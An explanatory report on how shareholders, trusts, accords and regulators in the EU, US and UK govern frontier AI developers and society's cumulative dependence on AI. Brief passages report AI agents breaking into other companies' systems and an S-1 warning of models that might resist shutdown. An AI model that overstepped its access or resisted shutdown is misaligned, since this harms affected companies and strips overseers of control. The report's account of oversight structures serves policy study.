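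Suppose a pension fund asks Anthropic to publish an estimate of how many junior posts its largest customers have stopped filling. The founders oppose the request, and all shareholders vote. If 37.5% of the Class A votes support it, as at Apple, the official result is 18.7% (0.375 × 49.9%). If 80% support it, the result is 39.9%. Even if all the Class A votes support it, the request fails with 49.9%.

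The arithmetic also affects whether shareholders can resubmit a proposal. A company may leave a proposal off the ballot if it covers much the same subject as an earlier one, the last vote was within three years, and support was below 5% after one vote, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more. At Anthropic, reaching those thresholds takes about 10%, 30% and just over 50% of the Class A votes, so a proposal needs majority support from ordinary shareholders to remain eligible after a third vote.

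Meta's figures need the same adjustment. Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of its votes in 2024, so if he opposed the request on misinformation, the 16.7% in favour came from the remaining 39% and made up at least 43% of other shareholders' votes. For years, Meta's management also resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to 18 billion dollars to settle the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The shareholders had identified a real cost, but the company faced it because of lawsuits brought on behalf of identifiable children. If a region runs short of radiologists, there may be no identifiable people on whose behalf to sue.

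### The trust at Anthropic and the foundation at OpenAI

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five members, who have no financial stake in the company and were chosen for their knowledge of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its single share lets it elect and remove directors. According to an Associated Press article published by Boston 25 News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects three of the seven directors outright, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have the majority, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Some less complete press accounts credit the trust with four seats.

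The trust cannot give the company orders or dismiss its chief executive. Dismissing him would take a majority of the board, so the three directors the trust elects would need at least one more vote. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that if the trustees disagreed with the board, they would have to go to the effort of removing directors and might not be able to remove a majority.

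The trust has used its power to appoint directors but, as far as is publicly known, has never removed one. Ewan Kingston, who studies business ethics, noted in a forum discussion that an appointment Anthropic announced in April 2026 gave directors chosen by the trust a majority on the board. Others may be able to override the trust. Fortune (2026) reported before the listing that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

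The trust's position may grow stronger with time. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' special share disappears. The trust would keep its right to elect directors, and no founder would have a majority of the other votes.

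A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI. Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the foundation appoints and removes the directors of the business, and its safety and security committee can require safeguards or halt the release of a model. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. There is no publicly known case of the committee stopping a release against management's wishes. It is also unclear whether "safety and security" covers the risk of too many people relying on a product that works well.

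The non-profit board made its most drastic use of its authority in November 2023, under the older structure, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, put pressure on the board, and Altman was back within five days. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. The board had the formal right to decide, but investors and staff could threaten to take their money and work elsewhere. The 2025 agreement may not be permanent. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune that he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the terms when it tries to list its shares.

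### What Anthropic has told its investors

A company that offers shares to the American public must file a document, known as an S-1, that describes its business and its risks. Anthropic made its S-1 public in late October 2026. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", of models that might resist being shut down, and of flaws that its models could pass on to the models they help build. It also said that the damage from a catastrophic incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover.

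Anthropic's S-1 contains much less about structural risk. In a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the company expects "economic disruption, similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude". Its response is to study the disruption, through published data on how people use Claude and a $200 million commitment to work with governments on the effects. Neither would limit how much work customers hand over to Claude. An S-1 is meant to warn buyers of what could reduce the value of their shares. The loss of skills among customers' staff may not reduce it, and customers' dependence on Claude might even raise it.

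Anthropic's finances would make it hard for its board to encourage restraint. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of 16.96 billion dollars and 69.8 billion dollars of purchase and lease commitments due within twelve months, nearly all for computing. Four quarters at that revenue would bring in 67.8 billion dollars, less than the commitments. Customers mostly pay by use, while many of these costs are fixed, so Anthropic needs people to give its models more work. But it also held 131.8 billion dollars in cash and short-term investments, which would let it bear a slower year if its directors wanted one. The company warned shareholders that its public purpose could lead it to delay or give up profitable opportunities.

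### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

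- technical controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. The signatories left open the possibility that lawmakers would later adopt its terms. The accord names no common auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports, so each company can choose who examines it and, in large part, how.

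The committee is voluntary, but its work could still have legal consequences. Directors of a Delaware company who receive an auditor's warning can no longer claim ignorance, and consciously ignoring evidence of unlawful conduct is one of the two ways to breach the duty of oversight. Whether a court would treat these reports as such evidence is untested. Even if one did, the listed dangers all involve a model that does something harmful, so an auditor could approve every control at every signatory while the signatories' customers went on closing training schemes.

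### Investors who own the whole market

Large diversified funds should care about the harm companies do to one another, because they own a slice of nearly every listed company. The economists James Hawley and Andrew Williams called them "universal owners". When one of the hundred firms automates, a fund with 5% of each firm gains 0.50 (5% of 10) and loses 0.75 (5% of 15). That leaves it 0.25 worse off for each firm that automates, and 25 worse off if they all do. The fund should therefore vote against automation at every firm, even though a shareholder who owned only one firm would want that firm to automate.

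The argument depends on who bears the losses. In that example the hundred firms bear all of them, but no investor's portfolio includes the losses of patients who wait longer for a diagnosis or graduates who never become radiologists. If automation moves income from wages to profits, a diversified fund gains, at least until people have too little to spend.

The funds' votes give the theory little support. BlackRock, the largest asset manager, backed 47% of environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2021 and about 4% in the year to June 2024. Vanguard, the second largest, backed none of the roughly 400 that it considered in the United States in 2024. The managers say that many of these proposals were too prescriptive or had no bearing on financial value. A fund can also vote against a report without supporting what the report would have described. But a universal owner that cared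 about costs across the economy would probably find at least a few proposals worth supporting. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns shares in thousands of companies on behalf of a whole country, voted for the request at Apple, so the theory may describe some owners better than it describes firms that manage other people's money.

Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, two American law professors, attribute the difference to the managers' fees. If a manager's work on one vote raises a company's value by $1 billion, a fund with 5% of the shares gains $50 million for its clients. At an annual fee of 0.05%, the manager earns another $25,000 a year, which would hardly pay for the research. The manager also risks offending companies whose pension plans it would like to run.

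One analytics firm estimates that by the end of 2026 index funds will buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic is offering. The funds will hold Class A shares, so the founders' single share will outvote them on any shareholder proposal.

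## What the statutes let sector regulators do

Sector regulators are public bodies that supervise one industry or one kind of product, such as banks or medicines. They can give a company's board orders, while shareholders can mostly only make requests. Statutes let these regulators inspect companies, ban products, impose fines or attach conditions to a licence. The European Union also has a general AI law, the AI Act of 2024, and leaves much of its enforcement to these existing bodies. American and British regulators mostly apply laws older than the technology.

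### Provider and deployer in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act bans a few practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Most AI systems fall into neither group, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

The EU AI Act puts its strict duties on deployers and providers. A provider is whoever places a system on the market under its own name, and the Act covers providers anywhere in the world if they sell in the EU. People who use AI for personal purposes have no deployer duties, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

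Most of the provider's work comes before the sale. It must manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and design the system so that a person can oversee it (Article 14). Deployers' duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, begin when they use the system. They must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system endangers people, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

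Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for this oversight. A hospital can therefore comply by putting one competent senior doctor in charge of its scan-reading software, without training a successor. When she retires, the hospital will have no competent overseer and will in principle have to stop using the software, even though it may by then have no other way to read its scans.

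### Two routes into the high-risk class

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law covers and that needs an independent assessment before sale. Software that reads medical scans usually qualifies this way, as a medical device. A system can also be high-risk because its purpose is on the Act's own list, which includes scoring people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and marking exams.

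Providers can escape the second route if their system performs only a narrow or preparatory task. Those that do must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission tried to drop the registration requirement, but legislators kept it, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' analyses. The database will therefore show outsiders which systems providers have judged exempt.

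The Commission issued draft guidelines on these rules on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day expects market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

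Several points in the draft matter for agents. A provider that describes its system as broadly applicable, without excluding high-risk uses, will have a high-risk system, according to a legal update on Mondaq. A system that gives a person a specific recommendation does more than prepare the decision. Another Mondaq article adds that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class, so a company cannot avoid the duties simply by having a person approve the system's outputs. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) notes that several agents feeding one decision count as a single system, and that foreseeable misuse does not by itself form part of a system's purpose.

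These tests all depend on what a single system is for, regardless of how many organisations rely on it, so the fortieth hospital to buy the software faces the same rules as the first.

### Later dates and a long exemption

The high-risk duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendment's preamble attributes them to late technical standards and to governments' slowness in setting up national authorities.

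The treatment of older systems may matter more than the delay. The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. If a company sells one copy of its scan reader in July 2028, it could keep selling identical copies for years, to all forty hospitals in the region, without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so a region of public hospitals would have a deadline that a private chain might never face. Many AI products change often enough to lose the exemption, but the rule gives companies a reason to avoid significant changes to an old design.

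The amendment also weakened a duty on staff "AI literacy". Companies previously had to ensure that the people operating their AI systems had a sufficient level of it. Now they must take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Even the earlier duty covered only the skills needed to use AI, so it would not have required a radiologist to be able to read a scan without it.

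A further change narrowed the first route into the high-risk class. According to the preamble, a component meant only for automation, convenience or efficiency does not perform a safety function, but it can still qualify if its failure would endanger people. Software that shortens a hospital's queue would probably not qualify, although a hospital could come to depend on it as much as on the scan reader.

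### The Commission's powers over models and agents

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*).

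A developer that fails to comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The 3% limit is the higher one when turnover exceeds 500 million euros. At a turnover of 60 billion euros, the maximum fine is 1.8 billion euros.

The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office a second set of powers, over AI systems rather than the models inside them. When the same company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, only the AI Office supervises the system's provider. Claude Code is an example, since Anthropic makes both the model and the program. The exceptions are medical devices and other products under EU product law, and some systems provided by banks, the police and the border authorities. National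 authorities supervise the company's customers when those customers are the deployers.

Under the European Union amendment, officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to explain its system. They can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about 8.2 million euros a day for the same developer. A national authority that suspects such a company of breaking the Act can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must answer within four months. The amendment promises the office adequate resources, subject to the EU's normal annual budget procedure.

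On paper these are the strongest powers that any regulator holds over a frontier developer. For now they apply to little, because the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027. They also do not cover most default settings. Ordinary programming is not a high-risk use, so Anthropic did not need the AI Office's permission to replace programmers' approvals with an automated check in August 2026.

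### Federal agencies and state laws in the United States

The United States has no general AI statute, and each federal agency applies its own law. The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive practices in most industries. It could sue a developer that exaggerated how well its agent works, but it can generally fine only companies that have already broken one of its rules or orders.

The Food and Drug Administration controls the sale of medical devices and has authorised more than a thousand that use AI, most of them in radiology. It does not regulate how doctors practise medicine or how hospitals are staffed. In finance, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. Federal bank examiners can inspect banks and some of the companies that perform services for them.

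The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission investigates discrimination by employers and can sue them. The Civil Rights Act also covers hiring methods that disadvantage a group without good reason, even if nobody intended it. A biased ranking system is most likely to cause this unintended kind of discrimination. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The agency still has the same formal authority but uses it less, and rejected applicants can still sue.

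States have passed laws that regulate developers directly. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires incident reports within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. For a company with 60 billion dollars in annual revenue, 3 million is 0.005 percent of that revenue. Illinois has taken up the subject in Senate Bill 315.

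California's definition of catastrophic risk shows how poorly these laws fit harm from cumulative dependence. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. A shortage that builds up over ten years in forty hospitals would not qualify, however many patients it harmed.

Two other California bills, both from 2025, concern the people who check AI. Senate Bill 813, as introduced, would have the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. Assembly Bill 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register and receive reports of misconduct. The register would fill a gap in the White House accord, which lets each company choose its own outside auditor. Neither bill would give the state power over how much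 work customers hand over to AI.

Federal law can displace, or pre-empt, any state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress had not passed such a law by early October 2026. States have kept legislating, as California's September laws on dismissals and layoff notices show, but a developer deciding how much to invest in compliance cannot be sure how long each law will last.

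### Britain's existing regulators

In 2023 the British government decided that regulators should use the powers they already had to apply five common principles to AI, including safety and fairness. The principles have no legal force of their own. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises how banks treat their customers and can fine senior managers personally for failures in the areas they run. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency controls the sale of medical software. The Information Commissioner's Office can fine companies up to 17.5 million pounds or 4% of worldwide turnover for misusing personal data, and the law it enforces includes safeguards for people subject to automated decisions.

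No British regulator has special powers over the developers of general-purpose models. The government's AI Security Institute tests their models only with the developers' agreement and cannot stop a release.

The Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals in England and enforces a rule that they must have enough suitably qualified and experienced staff. It could act against a hospital with one exhausted radiologist for 400 scans a day. But the rule concerns the staff a hospital needs for its current patients, so it would do little about a hospital that is well staffed this year and trains nobody.

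In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The difference a single regulator would make is easier to judge from a case that crosses several sectors.

### One agent at a bank, a hospital and an employer

Suppose a developer sells a general-purpose agent, built on its own model, to a bank, a hospital and a retailer in one EU country. The bank uses it to recommend whether to grant personal loans, the hospital to make first readings of scans, and the retailer to rank job applicants. All three uses would be high-risk once the duties apply.

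The developer's terms then strongly affect who carries the provider's duties. If the developer presents the agent as suitable for any task, the draft guidelines would treat it as high-risk from the start, and the developer would have to meet the requirements. The developer could instead exclude lending, medicine and hiring consistently in its contracts, instructions and advertising. Obligations can also pass to a deployer, as the legal update on Mondaq points out. A customer that used the agent for an excluded purpose would become the provider of a high-risk system. The retailer would then have to document and test an agent it did not build, on a model it cannot inspect. It could not count on the developer's help, because the Act does not require a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk use to hand over its documentation.

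The wording also changes who supervises. In the first case, the AI Office oversees the developer as provider of the lending and hiring systems. At the national level, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, financial supervisors check a bank's use of AI in its financial services, and medical device authorities normally check AI in those devices. The national government chooses the authority that supervises the retailer. In the second case, the bank and the retailer have become providers, so national authorities supervise the two systems, while the AI Office keeps its powers over the developer's model.

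The table shows who would look at each decision if the customers were in the EU, the United States or England.

| Decision | European Union | United States | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank refuses a loan | Financial supervisor | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, bank supervisors | Financial Conduct Authority |
| A company sells software that reads scans | Medical-device authority | Food and Drug Administration | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency |
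| The retailer rejects an applicant | Authority chosen by the government, data protection authority | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, state agencies | Equality and Human Rights Commission, Information Commissioner's Office |
| The developer releases a new model | AI Office | California, and New York from 2027 | None with power to stop it |
| The developer lets the agent do ordinary office work without asking | None | None | None |
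| The bank and the retailer stop hiring juniors | None | None | None |
| All three customers come to rely on the same model | None as a whole | None as a whole | None as a whole |

"None" means that no regulator routinely receives the information or has a clear power to change the decision. An authority could still learn of it from a complaint or the press. The sixth row leaves out the hospital's trainees because health services sometimes count them. In England, the National Health Service plans and funds specialist training posts, so its staff would probably notice 120 empty ones, but they would do so as funders, not as regulators of AI.

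The case in the last row has a second, less obvious problem. Suppose an update makes the agent slightly too cautious about people with gaps in their work history. The bank's supervisor might see a few more rejected loans, and the retailer's authority a few more rejected applicants. Each might treat the change as a problem at the one company it oversees, although the cause lies with the developer. In the EU, market surveillance authorities can propose joint investigations with one another and with the Commission, but only for systems that present a serious risk in at least two member states, and both authorities in this example are in the same country. They could still share information through ordinary coordination if one of them suspected a common cause.

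### The case for sector regulators, and where it runs out

Bank supervisors already understand credit, have a right to see a bank's books, and can threaten to withdraw the licence it needs to operate. The AI Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets financial supervisors build AI checks into their existing supervision. A new AI regulator would have to hire people who understand lending, radiology and employment law, often in competition with the companies it supervised. In medicine, the device authority can also compare an AI system's errors with those of the older equipment it replaces, which someone who knows only AI could not do.

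Sector rules also address dependence in ways that general AI laws do not. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support their critical functions. European financial supervisors can also oversee suppliers that many firms rely on, and in November 2025 they named 19 of them, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A hospital or retailer that builds its work around an AI agent has no equivalent duty under the AI Act. Even the financial rule is limited, because a bank can plan to switch AI suppliers without keeping anyone who can do the work by hand.

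American pilots may carry passengers only if they have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Regulators keep this rule although automation flies most of a modern airliner's route, so a statute can be written to protect a skill. A medical regulator could do something similar for radiologists, for example by requiring them to read a number of scans each month before seeing the software's answer. It would need power over practitioners, which device regulators usually lack. Such a rule also has a limit in aviation, because it keeps existing pilots in practice but does not require airlines to train new ones.

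Sector regulation has weaknesses partly because much of the work that companies give to agents, such as programming, writing and bookkeeping, belongs to no sector with a strong regulator. Cumulative dependence could grow fastest in that work. The Writers Guild's agreement has so far done more for screenwriters than any regulator has.

A single regulator like the one the British committee wants could follow one developer's agent across all its customers and spot the common fault in the lending and hiring systems. Each authority would also find it harder to assume that another was dealing with a problem. But merging the authorities in the table would not by itself fill the fifth and sixth rows. Nobody supervises those decisions because no statute covers them, and the new regulator would have the same gaps unless Parliament gave it powers over staffing, training or defaults.

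Such a power would have drawbacks. A regulator that could stop a retailer from automating its office would have to judge whether protecting the juniors was worth more than the lower prices it prevented, and the example of the hundred firms showed how much that judgment depends on figures nobody has. A duty to report would be a first step with fewer drawbacks. If large deployers told their sector regulators each year how many people they were training for work that AI now does, the bank's supervisor could see a decline across all its banks while there was still time to ask about it.

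## Whether any institution must monitor society's overall dependence on AI

Even if every sector regulator collected such reports, the bank supervisor would know only about banks and the medical regulator only about hospitals, so someone would still have to combine the figures. An institution that is only allowed to do this can stop when it is busy, so it matters whether any law or mandate requires it.

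### What a monitor would have to measure

Society's cumulative dependence on AI has four measurable parts: how many tasks AI does, how well people could still do them, how much the work relies on a few suppliers, and how long it would take to switch back. Existing figures mostly cover the first, and only indirectly.

Suppliers matter because they can fail many customers at once. If forty hospitals use different products that all run on the same model, one faulty update to that model can affect the whole region in a morning, whereas a faulty update to one of forty unrelated products would affect only one hospital.

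The time needed to switch back depends closely on how much human ability remains. Suppose the region of forty hospitals has to give up its software after losing some of its eighty senior readers. As before, each senior can train 1.5 juniors at a time, and training takes five years. Nobody retires in the meantime, and the region cannot hire from outside. With 32 seniors left, the region can train 48 juniors and return to eighty readers in five years. With 31, it falls just short and needs a second round, so recovery takes ten years. With 12 it takes fifteen, and with none it never happens. In each case, all forty hospitals were using the software before the switch, so a survey of adoption would have shown 100%.

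Testing people's skills is expensive but possible. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has tested about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies on literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. A health ministry could likewise ask a sample of doctors to read old scans without AI.

### The AI Act's definition of systemic risk

"Systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act is the legal term that sounds closest to cumulative dependence. Its definition matters because the AI Office can evaluate a model only to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their own models.

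The table applies the conditions in Article 3, point 65 to two versions of the hospital case. In the first, the hospitals buy scan readers from several small companies, none of which uses a general-purpose model. In the second, all forty hospitals use agents built on the same frontier model.

| Wording of the definition | Scan readers from several small companies | Agents built on one frontier model |
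|---|---|---|
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities" | No, ordinary capabilities are enough | Doubtful, since a weaker model could cause the same shortage |
| "of general-purpose AI models" | No | Yes |
| "significant impact on the Union market due to their reach" | No, each company is small | Possibly, if many regions buy the agents |
| or "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health or "the society as a whole" | Yes for all the products together, no for any one | Yes, if the model counts as a cause of the hospitals' hiring decisions |
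| "propagated at scale across the value chain" | No, the shortage spreads through hiring decisions | Partly, since the model reaches every hospital but does not decide whom they train |

The small companies' products fall outside the definition. The frontier model meets more of the conditions, but the risk may not be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The region would lose its trainees just as surely to a model two years behind.

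The Commission could argue for a broader reading. Legislators wrote in the preamble that systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Under this reading, a widely used agent's effect on training might count as a systemic risk of its model. But if ten developers each supplied a tenth of the hospitals, the Commission would have to show that each model had a significant effect, and perhaps no single model would.

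Developers that signed the EU's 2025 code of practice must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, so a developer could include dependence on AI if it judged that risk to be systemic.

The Act also requires the Commission, when it considers adding a use to the high-risk list, to weigh how far people are "dependent on the outcome produced with an AI system", for instance because they cannot opt out. This criterion covers a person whose benefits depend on an AI system's decision, but not a region where nobody is left who could check the system.

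### The AI Office and its advisers

A 2024 Commission decision directs the AI Office to monitor "the emergence of unforeseen risks stemming from general-purpose AI models". This wording is wider than Article 3 and could cover cumulative dependence caused by such models, but it doesn't require the office to estimate total dependence. On 16 November 2026 the office presented a stocktaking of AI capabilities, incidents, industrial application and automated AI research, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. If the office repeated the part on industrial application, it could grow into a count of the tasks AI does.

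Two groups advise the AI Office. The Scientific Panel of independent experts is tasked with "alerting the AI Office of possible systemic risks at Union level", so the narrow definition of systemic risk limits its alerts too. The Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, is a "general advisory body to the European Commission and the AI Board", the board of member states. The AI Office invited the Forum to discuss AI companions or AI agents as subjects for its advice. Either subject would involve dependence, but the Forum cannot demand data.

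*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission recently asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. An open letter to EU leaders, also described by Uuk, criticises the strictest duties for depending on developers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. Verifying those claims would provide information about the models but not about the organisations that rely on them.

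Deployers may provide more useful data. From December 2027, public bodies and some companies, such as lenders, must assess how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before using them, and send the results to a national authority. The Commission has drafted a common template, which it plans to turn into an automated tool on an EU platform. If every public employer filled in the same form, officials could count how many use AI to rank job applicants. But the Act doesn't require deployers to report how many people they still train for the work. The data would also leave out AI that reads medical scans, because it is high-risk as a medical device and this duty covers only uses on the Act's own list.

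### The AI institutes and the Super Intelligence Force

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, aims to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". This aim is broad enough to include dependence, and the institute has moved towards studying it by surveying people about their emotional use of chatbots. About a third of the people it surveyed in Britain had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous year. But the institute has no statutory powers, so companies can refuse to answer its questions or take part in its tests.

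The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a narrower job. The Commerce Department gave it that name in 2025 and made it "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing commercial AI, with an emphasis on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Developers take part by agreement.

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, brings together officials from intelligence, defence, trade regulation and personnel. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes its task as "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government to ensure that America continues to lead" in AI. Trump added that the group would protect the interests of all Americans. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that the announcement did not indicate what authority the group would have.

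Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group will examine risks in finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, and has 120 days to report to the president. Few other bodies look across so many sectors, and it could ask how many of those sectors rely on the same models. The reported list of topics includes cybersecurity, civil liberties and the consequences of excessive regulation, but not the loss of skills. One report would also measure dependence only once, when the problem is how it changes over time. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that a related Justice Department task force is meant to protect against "the misuse of SI" (the administration's term for AI) by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters.

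### What financial bodies know about shared AI suppliers

Financial regulators learned from the 2008 crisis that they had to watch the system as a whole, and governments created bodies to do so. A bank protects itself prudently by selling falling assets, but if every bank sells the same assets at once, the price collapses and all of them are in trouble.

The law that set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in 2010 makes it responsible for the "macro-prudential oversight of the financial system within the Union". The law defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" with serious consequences for the wider economy. Unlike the AI Act's definition, this does not tie the risk to a particular product, so it would cover a financial system that is fragile even though its individual banks are sound. In 2025 the ESRB's scientific advisers listed similar models and overreliance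 among the features of AI that could make a crisis worse.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is legally responsible for the "identification of, monitoring of, and taking of action to remove or reduce, systemic risks". Under its charter, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created, must "assess vulnerabilities affecting the global financial system". It coordinates national authorities, and its decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations".

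The most detailed account of how financial authorities monitor AI is the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It draws on 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Most respondents collected some data on AI, usually through voluntary surveys, but fewer than half did so every year and none did so more often. Only a few tried to judge which AI services were critical. The FSB found little evidence that authorities were studying in depth how easily a firm could replace its AI supplier.

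Some of the best figures on dependence come from a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Outside companies had implemented 33% of the firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The three most-named model suppliers received 44% of all mentions, up from 18% in 2022. The firms rated only about 16% of the externally implemented uses as highly important to their business, although they were judging their own dependence.

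The 44% doesn't show how many firms rely on the top three model suppliers, which a monitor would want to know. If a hundred firms had each named three suppliers, and the top three received 132 of the 300 mentions, as few as 44 firms might rely on the top three, if each of them named all three, or all hundred might rely on at least one. The survey is also old for a subject that changes this fast. By October 2026, the trade publication PYMNTS had found in its own research that newer AI tools were widely deployed or embedded in data and technology work at 95% of large financial firms, according to its article *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

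The Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggests indicators that match parts of cumulative dependence fairly well. Authorities could list AI uses by importance, record how far systems decide on their own, and count the firms using each pre-trained model. Replaceability is harder to measure, and for that the FSB suggests comparing the price and performance of rival services. Its proposed workforce indicator counts AI-related roles, which would increase as firms automated, whether or not anyone could still do the old work.

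Outages may provide better evidence. The FSB cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), who found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, price variation and the gap between buying and selling prices. This shows investors were using the tool, but an outage of a few hours cannot show whether they could manage without it for a year.

Inconsistent definitions are another obstacle. Some banks classify a purchased model they have adapted as third-party and others classify it as their own, so two identical banks can report different levels of dependence. Model suppliers are often outside financial regulators' reach, and most surveys do not include them.

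Financial bodies have since become more worried about shared suppliers, mainly as a route for cyberattacks. In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 ministers that firms should prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*, in The Straits Times, reports that he also warned that reliance on a handful of technology companies could undermine confidence in the whole market. The Financial Stability Board's (2026) summary of the letter calls on institutions to make sure that their critical suppliers can withstand disruption.

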